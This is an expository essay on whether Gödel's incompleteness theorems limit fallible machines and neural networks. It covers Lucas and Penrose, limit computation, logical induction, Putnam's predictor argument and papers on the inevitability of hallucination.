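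Chalmers, following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, attributes the contradiction to the mathematician's certainty of being sound. Suppose a thinker, computational or not, can reason about their own beliefs and is certain of never believing a contradiction. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to "the thinker does not believe S". The thinker can work out that if they believed S, they would believe both that they believe it and that they do not. Because they are certain of their own consistency, they conclude that they do not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so they now believe S and have contradicted themselves.

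This reasoning doesn't depend on the thinker being a computer. McCullough's own review of the book, quoted in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006), likewise concludes that the limit is on how well we can reason about our own reasoning, and that it gives humans no advantage over computers.

In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restricted the thinker's assertions to statements that a particular program never halts. He argued that a hypothetical non-computational oracle that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind could trust itself without contradiction. That seems right, because the claim that the oracle is sound is not about a program, so the oracle never has to assert it.

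If a computational system F contains enough arithmetic, being sound about statements that a program never halts amounts to being consistent, and "F is consistent" means that a program searching F for a contradiction never halts. A consistent machine therefore cannot both identify its own program and assert with certainty that the program is sound. Penrose responds that we are not machines, and Chalmers that we do not have this certainty. A system that makes mistakes has little basis for being certain that it is sound.

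### Machines that make mistakes

Turing discussed fallible machines before Lucas and Penrose made their arguments. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that several theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but that they imply nothing about a machine that may make mistakes. He asked that machines be given the same "fair play" as human mathematicians, who also make mistakes. In his 1950 paper, he added that people give wrong answers too often to be justified in taking much pleasure in a machine's error.

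Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that we correct them when we notice them. A truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, and we would not, so in his view we are "not so much inconsistent as fallible". He thought a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Lucas also considered a machine that hides its contradictions, for example by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He called this irrational, because the machine would accept a rule of inference in one case and reject it in another.

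Lucas therefore considers a machine that follows consistent rules apart from its slips, and one that will assert anything. A trained network may be neither. Its wrong answers come from the same calculation as its right ones, so there may be no error-free set of rules that it is failing to follow. It can also contradict itself without asserting everything, as did the network that gave 91 as a prime.

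The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a simple example in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995). (The star is Penrose's symbol for a belief that a thinker regards as unassailable.) A program prints "P and not-P" in response to almost every sentence P, but prints "False" in response to "The earth is flat". A consistent formal system describes the program's steps, since the computer is never in two states at once, but that system describes the computer, not the earth. So if someone handed McDermott a program and claimed it embodied him, he would have no reason to believe that all its conclusions were correct.

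Daniel Dennett compared mathematics with chess in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). No practical algorithm guarantees checkmate, yet computers play superb chess using algorithms that tend to find good moves. Similarly, an algorithm might be very good at finding mathematical truths without being guaranteed to find them or to avoid falsehoods.

Unlike McDermott and Dennett, the logician Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his view. His own reason was that mathematicians find proofs through heuristics, insight and earlier experience, rather than by listing all possible proofs until one ends with the right theorem. Only the finished proof can be checked mechanically. This is a good objection to treating a mathematician as a theorem-listing machine, but neural networks do not work by listing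 theorems either. Feferman also believed that machines could not share the understanding needed to find proofs. That belief is harder to maintain since November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Filtering out the errors

Penrose accepted that "bottom-up" learning procedures, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, might produce a robot whose final program was too complicated for anyone to understand. He therefore applied his argument to the procedures that produce the program, which AI researchers know because they wrote them. These procedures are computations, and a computer can also simulate the robot's environment and any random inputs.

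Penrose's robots put a star on the mathematical claims they regard as unassailable. Suppose one could remove the few errors among these claims. The remaining claims would be the theorems of a sound formal system, which a program could construct from the training procedure. The robots know how they were made, so they could construct this system's Gödel sentence, see that it is true, and star it. But the sentence is not a theorem of the system, which was supposed to include everything the robots correctly star. Penrose concludes that no such procedure can produce a robot that understands mathematics as humans do.

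Penrose is right that the theory of computation still covers a machine that learns. The training program, the data and the random numbers determine a network's weights, so training and later use amount to one long computation. The weak point in his argument is the step that removes the machine's errors.

One of Penrose's proposals is to simulate every possible version of the robot and its environment and let the robots vote. If starred errors are rare, random and independent, the majority will almost never be wrong. But networks that learn in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes, and voting does not remove an error that most of the voters share. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, describes experiments in which slightly altered pictures made image classifiers fail. The effect was not confined to one network or one set of training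 data.

McDermott asks what a star would correspond to in human practice. Publication in a good journal is not enough, because Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and nobody exposed its error until 1890. Penrose responds that such errors are correctable. He argues that, since he needs to consider only finitely many starred claims, it would take a kind of "conspiracy" to stop every computational procedure from weeding out the false ones.

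The robots could be uncertain of the filtered system's Gödel sentence without any conspiracy. A finite table of the right answers exists, but to be certain of the sentence they would first have to know which table it is.

McDermott extracts a valid theorem from this part of the book. It concerns an algorithm that answers questions about whether programs halt and that may revise its answers. An answer counts as settled if the algorithm gives it early enough and keeps it until a deadline. McDermott imagines giving the world's mathematicians 500 years to answer a question and another 500 to look for mistakes. If all the algorithm's settled answers are correct, there is a question within a fixed size limit that it never settles. The question is about a program that collects the algorithm's settled answers. As Penrose noticed, raising the size limit makes this program only slightly longer, so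 the question fits under a high enough limit. But people could answer this question only if they knew that the algorithm's settled answers were all correct, and McDermott sees no way they could prove that.

### What a fallible network can print

Suppose a language model writes proofs in the set theory ZF. With ordinary programming tools, it can also construct G(ZF), the Gödel sentence for ZF, because the construction is mechanical. The model can then print G(ZF) and state that it is true. If ZF is consistent, the statement is correct, even though G(ZF) has no proof in ZF. This contradicts no theorem, and a program with a single instruction to print G(ZF) could do the same. Such a program understands nothing, but Lucas's claim was about what a machine can produce as true. Mathematicians who accept G(ZF) don't have a ZF proof of it either, and rely instead on their confidence in ZF.

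Lucas anticipated systems that the Gödel question would not defeat, and wrote that they would not be machines "within the meaning of the act". He was thinking of systems so complex that their parts no longer explained their behaviour. The one-instruction program is not that complex, and it is entirely mechanical.

The case is different when the formal system is built from the model's own assertions. Let T be the theory containing all logical consequences of those assertions and the axioms of Robinson arithmetic (Q), and let G(T) be its Gödel sentence. If the model asserts G(T), then T proves G(T), which makes G(T) false. The model therefore cannot correctly assert G(T).

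People face the same obstacle. McCullough offered the example "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose held this as an unassailable belief, he would be wrong, but anyone else can accept it. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which concerns methods that all mathematicians share. The example still shows that humans, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth about themselves.

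Now suppose the model has also asserted that 91 is prime, which makes T inconsistent. T then proves every sentence, including G(T), so G(T) is false. When asked whether G(T) is true, the model can correctly answer "no". A mathematician who played Lucas's game against this model and announced that G(T) was true would be wrong.

### The limit that survives

A narrower claim does hold. If a program can list a system's assertions, and they are all true, then they leave out some truth of arithmetic, because no program can list every truth of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods. If the assertions are also closed under logic and include enough arithmetic, the system's Gödel sentence is one of the truths they leave out.

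Gödel's limit applies only if everything the machine asserts is true. A program that answers "yes" to every sentence asserts all the truths of arithmetic, along with all the falsehoods. A machine that learns can therefore omit fewer truths by accepting some errors, and Gödel's theorem does not determine how many errors this requires. The same limit applies to human mathematicians if a program could in principle list everything they would assert. Lucas and Penrose deny that any program could do this, but Gödel's theorem alone does not prove them right.

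### Recent uses against neural networks

Bishop repeats Penrose's halting argument and concludes that computation cannot produce mathematical insight, in a neural network or anything else. In Bishop's version, A formalises all the procedures mathematicians use to establish that computations never stop. Like Penrose, Bishop holds that A must be sound because any mistake in it would eventually come to light. But that would not be enough for us to know which of today's procedures are free of mistakes, and the argument requires a procedure that we already know to be sound.

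Even if the argument worked for A, it might not work for a neural network, which need not be sound. Bishop's paper describes a network that classified a specially altered toy turtle as a rifle from every angle tested. To extend the argument to such networks, Bishop would need something like Penrose's account of how to filter out a learner's errors, but leaves that account outside the paper's scope.

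Bishop also cites Penrose's remark that none of his critics in a 1995 symposium had disputed his conclusion about knowably sound algorithms. Two of those critics, Chalmers and McDermott, accepted it because they thought it was no threat to artificial intelligence. McDermott called it "correct but harmless to AI research". Bishop misquotes the conclusion, writing "argument" where Penrose wrote "algorithm". The misquoted version is false, because mathematicians use arguments they know to be sound whenever they check a short proof.

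*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) lists the Gödelian argument among the grounds for its main claim, that current neural networks cannot lead to artificial general intelligence at any scale. But the appendix that discusses the argument, titled "Argument against the Gödelian argument", does not support that claim. It restates Lucas's argument and Penrose's second argument, then questions their assumptions. Bui identifies one of these as the assumption that the mind is inherently different from the logic of a formal system, which is what Lucas was trying to prove. Bui also cites a published refutation of Penrose by Selmer Bringsjord.

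The argument would not suit Bui's purpose even if it were sound. Bui thinks that today's networks have the wrong structure and outlines what a better design would need, but Lucas and Penrose make no distinction between programs. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, accordingly classifies the direct form of the Gödelian argument as a claim that no Turing machine can generate language at a human level. This is a much stronger claim than saying that networks cannot represent some skill, or cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. If true, it would rule out Bui's improved design along with today's networks, unless the new design ran on hardware that no ordinary computer could simulate.

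## Does guessing, revising or using chance escape incompleteness?

Gödel's theorem is about programs that list sentences and never take one back. Neural networks differ in at least three ways. Training revises their answers, sampling adds chance, and their outputs come with probabilities. Logicians have worked out what each can achieve on its own, and revision achieves the most.

### Answers that may change

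Two papers in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* examined what programs can settle if they may revise their answers. *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) considered programs that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such a program solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct and the same. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) let a program change its answer finitely often and did not require that anyone could tell which answer was its last. A type of question that a program can answer in this way is limit-computable. Formally, a set A is limit-computable if there is a computable function f such that, for each x, the value f(x, s) at stage s is 1 for all large enough s if x is in A, and 0 for all large enough s if it is not.

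The halting problem is limit-computable. At stage s, a procedure can run the given program for s steps and answer "halts" if it has stopped and "does not halt" otherwise. If the program stops after 5,000 steps, the first 4,999 answers are wrong and all later ones are right. If it runs forever, every answer is right. So for every program, the answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. But someone who sees "does not halt" at stage one million cannot tell whether that answer is final. Putnam remarks that even when we have reached the correct answer, we are "never sure" that we have. No program can calculate, for every program, a stage by which the answer has settled, because that would make the halting problem decidable.

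Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge* describes a similar procedure that outputs "consistent" until it finds a contradiction. For the set theory ZF, it outputs "consistent" today. If ZF is consistent, that output is correct and will never change, even though ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

Some questions need more changes. If the question is whether program A halts while program B does not, a guesser can start with "no", switch to "yes" if A halts, and return to "no" if B halts too. Putnam proved that the sets that can be guessed with a fixed maximum number of changes are exactly those built from computably enumerable sets using "and", "or" and "not". If the number of changes must be finite but has no fixed maximum, the sets are the limit-computable ones, which are exactly those a program could decide if it had correct answers about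 halting. Given such answers, a program can check whether the guess about x ever changes after stage 1, after stage 2, and so on, until it finds a stage after which the guess stays the same. That guess is correct. Conversely, a program that relies on correct halting answers can be run at each stage s with that stage's halting guesses instead. With the correct answers, it would consult only finitely many of them, so from some stage on the guesses it needs are all correct, and so is its result.

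Even with revision, no program can answer in the limit whether any given program halts on every input. Suppose a program L could. We could then write a program D that, on input n, goes through L's guesses about D from stage n onwards and halts at the first "no". If L settles on "no", D always finds a "no", so it halts on every input. If L settles on "yes", D runs forever on all large enough inputs. L is wrong about D in both cases.

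Arithmetical truth is even further out of reach. Every limit-computable set can be defined in arithmetic, because the statement "there is a stage after which every guess is yes" translates into arithmetic. Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetical truth has no such definition, so it is not limit-computable. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) studied functions built with any finite number of limit operations, but these cannot compute arithmetical truth either, because each limit only makes the arithmetical definition longer.

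### A complete theory in the limit

Peano arithmetic has many complete, consistent extensions. No program can list the theorems of any of them, but a program can compute one in the limit. To define this extension, we go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic in order. We keep each sentence if it is consistent with Peano arithmetic and everything kept so far, and otherwise we keep its negation.

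No program can perform this consistency test, but a program can approximate it. At stage s, it treats a set of sentences as consistent if it has not found a contradiction in s steps of searching. The first decision changes at most once, if the search finds a contradiction. After the first decision settles, the second changes at most once more, and so on. The first ten decisions together can change at most 1,023 times, but no program can calculate, for every n, when the first n decisions have settled. Jockusch and Soare (1972) credit Scott and Tennenbaum with the theorem that Peano arithmetic has a complete extension exactly as hard to compute as the halting problem.

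The resulting theory T is complete and consistent and contains Peano arithmetic. By Rosser's theorem, no theory whose theorems a program can list has all three properties. But T contains falsehoods, since otherwise arithmetical truth would be limit-computable. The order of the list affects which falsehoods T contains. Suppose the first sentence is "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By the second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot refute this sentence, so the procedure keeps it forever. T then includes the false claim that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed.

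### Experimental logics

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, gave a general model of theories that change by trial and error. An experimental logic is a mechanical rule that determines which formulas it accepts at each moment and what justifies them. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* explains that axioms can come and go. A formula is recurring if the logic accepts it at infinitely many moments, and stable if, from some moment on, the logic always accepts it with the same justification. The logic is convergent if every recurring formula is stable. The theorem sets of convergent experimental logics are exactly the limit-computable sets.

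Jeroslow proved a version of incompleteness for convergent experimental logics. If such a logic is consistent, contains Peano arithmetic and is closed under logical deduction, it omits some true sentence of the form "this search never succeeds". Godziszewski gives a proof, which we can restate using a program like D.

Let T be the set of the logic's theorems, and let S be the sentence "D runs forever on some input". On input n, the new D checks the guesses about whether T contains S, from stage n onward, and halts at the first "yes".

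- If T does not contain S, the guesses settle on "no", so D runs forever on some input n. T cannot contain the true sentence "D runs forever on input n", because S follows from it.
- If T contains S, the guesses are "yes" from some stage t onwards. T cannot contain the true sentence "every guess from stage t onwards is yes", because it implies that D halts on every input, which contradicts S.

If a complete theory omits "this search never succeeds", it must contain "this search succeeds". Every complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that is computable in the limit therefore contains a false statement that some program halts. This gives some mathematical content to Turing's remark that the theorems imply nothing about a machine that may make mistakes.

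### Which parts of Gödel's theorems survive

The table compares theories containing Peano arithmetic whose theorems a program can list with those whose theorems a program can only compute in the limit. A "false halting claim" is a theorem that some program halts, when that program actually runs forever.

| Statement | Program lists the theorems | Program computes them in the limit |
|---|---|---|
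| If the theory is consistent, it is incomplete | True | Can fail |
| If it makes no false halting claims, it is incomplete | True | True |
| If it is sound, it is incomplete | True | True |
| If it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency | True | Can fail |
| If it makes no false halting claims, it cannot prove that it makes none | True | True |

*Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) shows that Rosser's version of the first theorem, which assumes only consistency, does not extend to theories that are definable in arithmetic but that no program can list. It also identifies errors in two published proofs of the opposite claim. Incompleteness still follows from stronger assumptions than consistency. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) reports that, in general, the more complex a theory's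 definition is, the more complex the sentences it must be right about for incompleteness to follow. Sound theories definable in arithmetic are incomplete, however complex the definition.

The main source on the second theorem is Chao and Seraji's *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σₙ-definable theories* (2016), which generalises the theorem to those theories. According to *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026), Kikuchi and Kurahashi found the same generalisation independently. Chao and Seraji also construct complete theories that prove slightly weaker statements about their own reliability than the generalisation rules out, which shows that it cannot be improved. The simplest case is a complete, limit-computable theory that proves its own consistency.

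The step-by-step construction of T shows how T can prove its own consistency. If "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is first on the list, the procedure keeps it, because it is true and so cannot lead to a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can also prove that if it is consistent, then so is everything the procedure builds from it. T contains both statements, and together they imply that T is consistent. This is not very reassuring, since T still contains a false halting claim.

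### Tossing coins

A program with random input can do some things that no ordinary program can. An ordinary program cannot print a string of high Kolmogorov complexity at every length, because the program and the length would together be a short description of each string. A million coin tosses almost certainly produce such a string. Chance does not help, however, when only one infinite sequence of answers is right. Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proved in 1956 that if a randomised program produces one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, an ordinary program can compute it. When the probability is above one half, the ordinary program simulates all possible coin tosses and takes the majority answer for each place in the sequence. Fixing the first few tosses suitably raises a smaller probability above one half.

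Peano arithmetic has infinitely many complete extensions, so this theorem does not rule out producing one by tossing coins. Levin notes in *Forbidden Information* that this method does work for some artificial theories. One such theory has infinitely many symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each of which can be true or false. Whenever a program of at most n/2 bits prints a string of n bits, with n at least 20, the theory has an axiom that the first n symbols do not match that string. A program can list these axioms. No deterministic program can complete the theory consistently, because it would produce a sequence whose long initial stretches have short descriptions, which the axioms forbid. But assigning true or false to each symbol by tossing a coin gives a consistent completion with a probability above 99 per cent, because so few strings can be compressed to half their length.

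The same trick does not work for Peano arithmetic. In another 1972 paper, Jockusch and Soare proved that no randomised program produces a complete, consistent extension of it with positive probability. Levin's proof of a stronger result suggests a short argument. Let C be a randomised program that is supposed to produce such an extension. If any given program accepts or rejects an input, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, so C's output must agree with the result.

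For any number n, let E be a program that processes 2ⁿ inputs in order. For each input, E simulates C on all possible coin tosses, keeping only the outcomes in which C was right about E's earlier verdicts. E waits until one of the statements "E accepts this input" and "E does not accept this input" appears in kept outcomes with a total probability of more than 1/2ⁿ, then makes that statement false. Each verdict therefore makes C wrong in a new set of outcomes with probability above 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so E gives fewer than 2ⁿ verdicts and waits forever on some input.

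On that input, the probability that C gives any particular answer without having already been wrong is at most 1/2ⁿ. A complete theory must give one of the two answers, so C succeeds with a probability of at most 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.2 per cent for n = 10 and two in a million for n = 20. Since the bound holds for every n, the probability that C produces a complete, consistent extension is zero.

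A program can still answer finitely many questions acceptably by lucky guessing. Levin shows that the probability of answering all n-bit questions acceptably falls roughly in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. A program can come close to this limit by using about n coin tosses to guess how many programs of up to n bits halt. If the guess is right, it can work out which ones halt.

To exclude other methods as well as coin tosses, Levin uses mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two strings together instead of separately. He proves that any set of acceptable answers to all n-bit questions has nearly n bits of mutual information with the beginning of one particular number. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) discusses the version for Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, in which every complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic has infinite mutual information with Ω. Ordinary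 computation cannot increase mutual information by more than a small constant, and chance adds k bits with a probability of only about 1/2ᵏ.

Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep recognising new axioms as evident, in a way that no machine could imitate, until every clear mathematical question had an answer. Levin rejects this hope by assuming an "Independence Postulate", which is roughly that no physical process produces much information about a specific mathematical sequence unless a short program can generate the sequence. Levin admits that no one can prove the postulate, and compares it to the physical principle that no one can generate power from uniform heat. The theorem about coin tosses does not depend on the postulate.

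A revising program's answers converge to a complete extension without violating Levin's conservation laws. At each stage, the program has produced only finitely many provisional answers and cannot determine which are final.

### Prices instead of proofs

A reasoner might also give each sentence a probability instead of judging it true or false. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help here, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows all logical consequences. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a reasoner who follows this rule must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even before calculating the digit.

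*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced these rules with a criterion based on a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, and that price serves as the sentence's probability. A slow deductive process also publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

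The traders in this market are programs that buy and sell shares using any strategy they can compute in polynomial time, so their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On a given day, a trader's shares have a value for each way of assigning true and false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if these values have no upper limit over time, while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day, and each share makes a profit of 50 cents once the theorem is published. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

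Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. A self-referential sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" could make this impossible. At 40 cents the sentence is true, so traders buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

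A logical inductor's prices have several useful properties:

- Each price converges, and the limiting prices form a consistent probability distribution. Theorems go to 1 and refutable sentences to 0.
- If a polynomial-time program can generate a sequence of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before their proofs appear.
- If the digits of π look random to every program with comparable resources, "the n-th digit is a 7" gets a probability close to 10 per cent for large n.

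Sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes keep probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on it when the price dropped below 1/4 of a dollar, 25 cents when it dropped below 1/16, 12.5 cents when it dropped below 1/64, and so on, buying at least 2, 4 and 8 shares with these first three purchases. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, each share could still be worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, which is impossible. The same argument for the sentence's negation shows that the price cannot approach 1.

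This depends on valuing shares by what could still be true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only when a proof appeared would be a market in provability. Shares in an unprovable sentence would then be worthless. In Garrabrant and colleagues' market, traders can make money from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose the theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5, and once "A or B" has been proved, together they must be worth at least $10.

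Incompleteness thus remains as permanent uncertainty. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that the theory has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long, for larger and larger n. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays below 1 in the limit.

The result about coin tosses also implies that no program can calculate the limiting probabilities to any desired accuracy. If one could, a randomised program could use them to choose between each sentence and its negation in turn, taking its earlier choices into account. With probability 1, this would produce a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which the coin-toss result rules out. So although a program can compute the price on any given day, there is no general way to tell how far that price is from its final value.

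Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a time that the researchers can bound only poorly.

### One stage of training

A trained network corresponds to a single stage of such a process. Training produces a sequence of networks with slightly different weights, but developers eventually stop and release one of them. Stopping can prevent later corrections. For example, if the halting procedure is stopped at stage one million, it becomes an ordinary program that gives a wrong answer for every program that halts after more than a million steps, because it never reaches the stage at which it would have corrected that answer.

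A network with a bounded context can take in only finitely many questions. If training converged to the right answers, the network would answer all of them correctly at some stage, but no general method can calculate which stage that is. Real training also gives little reason to expect such convergence. The halting procedure improves because it keeps running the programs it is asked about, whereas a network learns from finitely many examples and can keep repeating their errors. A developer could connect the network to a program that keeps searching for proofs and revising its answers. The combined system could then answer halting questions in the limit, but it still could not show users when an answer was final.

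Random sampling does not replace the missing stages, since no randomised program has a positive chance of producing a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. The network's probabilities do not make it a logical inductor either. The probability it gives to "yes" after a mathematical question resembles a logical inductor's price on one day, but the market criterion applies to the infinite sequence of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after arbitrary changes to its prices on finitely many days, so any network's probabilities, however bad, could be one day's prices in a logical inductor.

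## Which limits hold for every computable learner?

Gödel's theorems apply to a network only if its assertions form a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Some related limits hold for any program that makes predictions or answers questions, even one that is often wrong, because their proofs apply diagonalisation to the program's outputs rather than to a list of theorems. However, the errors these proofs guarantee may occur only on inputs that nobody will ever supply.

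### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

In 1963, Putnam used diagonalisation to criticise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, with rules for how strongly past observations support a forecast. The argument concerns computable predictors, which are programs that take the bits observed so far and always halt with a forecast of the next one. To defeat such a predictor, we run it on the empty string and make the first bit the opposite of its forecast. We then run it on that bit, make the second bit the opposite of the new forecast, and so on. The predictor is wrong at every step, yet the sequence is computable, because these instructions are themselves a program.

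Suppose the predictor forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first forecasts 0, so the first bit is 1. It then forecasts 1, so the second bit is 0. The bits are now tied, so it forecasts 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence continues 101010 forever. A predictor that starts with 0 and then always forecasts a change from the last bit would be wrong only once on this sequence. But an endless run of 1s defeats that predictor, and the majority rule would be wrong only once on that run.

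Combining the two rules does not help. Let a third predictor follow whichever rule has made fewer errors so far, and the majority rule if they are tied. The sequence that defeats it begins 10011100. After these eight bits, the combined predictor has made eight errors, the majority rule six and the change rule five. Every error of the combined predictor is also an error of the rule it is following, so both rules keep making errors forever.

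Randomizing the predictor does not help either. A program can estimate how likely the predictor is to forecast 0 or 1 next and output the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than random guessing.

The argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but no single computable sequence defeats every predictor, because the program that generates a sequence can also predict it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes Putnam's point as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to be computable and requiring it to eventually succeed on every computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, meets the second requirement by considering all programs that fit the data and giving more weight to shorter ones. It fails the first because a program can only approximate its forecasts. Sterkenburg concludes that no learning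 method is universal, and that each relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

Most predictors will never be given the sequence that makes them fail. The weather, for example, does not depend on the forecast. But an opponent with a copy of a program that plays a guessing game could run the copy and do the opposite of what it predicts every time.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

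No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but a weaker goal is to learn all the simple ones. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) studies this goal. Legg defines a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

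Putnam's construction gives a lower limit on the complexity of a good predictor. The program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

Such predictors exist, and they need only slightly more than n bits. One of them stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print infinite sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough output, then forecasts the next bit from the first one that agrees with the observations. This eventually works because there are only finitely many candidates. A predictor needs to be complex only if it must learn all these sequences. A very simple predictor that always forecasts 0 learns some extremely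 complex sequences, namely those that begin with a long random string followed only by zeros.

Legg also proves a relative of Chaitin's theorem about unprovable complexity. For any suitable formal system F, once n exceeds some threshold, F cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. As in Chaitin's proof, a program could search F for such a proof and output the predictor. This program would need only about log n bits beyond a description of F, but the predictor's complexity must be about n, so the search fails for large n. Legg states the theorem for consistent systems, but the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, because the statement the search finds must be true.

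Legg estimates that m is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F and programming language, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This theorem is probably not why machine learning has become largely experimental. A large network's weights take up billions of bits, far more than a thousand, so the network is easily long enough to be a powerful predictor in this sense. And few people want to prove that a network learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

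Legg also proved that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program reaches the n-th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. Only the remaining sequences require complex predictors, and any program that prints one of them takes at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the n-th bit for infinitely many n. For n = 100, that is more than 10³⁰ steps, so no deployed system will receive much data from such a source. The short predictor is also impractical, since it needs exponentially many steps for each forecast. Developers' difficulties come from limited data and computing time, which this theory leaves out.

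### The same device applied to language models

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use diagonalisation to argue that nobody can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a program that takes any string as input, always halts, and outputs a string. A "ground truth" function f gives the single correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

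Their proof starts with any family of models that a program can list, such as all models whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Each model has a state before training and a state after each training example. Xu and colleagues list all the states of all the models, and separately list all strings. They then define f on the i-th string as some output that differs from the outputs of the first i states on that string. The k-th state is therefore wrong on every string from the k-th onwards. So every state of every model in the family is wrong on infinitely many inputs, even though f is computable.

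A model trained on examples from f can memorise all of them and still be wrong on later strings. The construction fixes f one string at a time, and the combined list places each state late enough that f's values on its training examples are already fixed before f is made to differ from that state's output.

No program can list exactly the programs that always halt, so for computable models in general, Xu and colleagues prove only that each model has a computable ground truth on which all its states make infinitely many errors. Different models may need different ground truths. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, find a single ground truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. No program can compute this ground truth, since that program would be a model without errors.

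According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli concluded that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The weakest step in their paper's argument is the claim that the formal world of f, the function the proof treats as correct, is part of the real world. They construct f by changing the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs were right. If a model answers "4" to 2 + 2, f may count that as an error. The theorem shows that no model computes every computable function, but not that the functions a model fails to compute give the true answers to questions people ask.

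One can repair the step for questions about programs, which do have true answers. Let D be a program that runs the model on the question "What does D print?" and then prints something other than the model's answer. If the model's random numbers are fixed, any definite answer it gives is false, though "I don't know" would not be. A question that quoted D in full would include all the model's weights and be too long for the model's context, but a short question could name the file that contains D. So a given model cannot correctly answer some real questions, though hardly anyone would ask them except to demonstrate this limit.

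Xu and colleagues also list problems whose correct answers do not depend on the model. Deciding sentences of Presburger arithmetic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so a model with a polynomial time limit cannot decide them all correctly. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet means writing 2ⁿ strings, which is over a million for n = 20. These limits concern long inputs or huge outputs, and they apply to any software with the same time limit.

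Xu and colleagues infer from their main theorem that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. The theorem does not support that advice, because it applies equally to pacemaker software, which also fails to compute some function. There may be good reasons for the advice that don't depend on the theorem.

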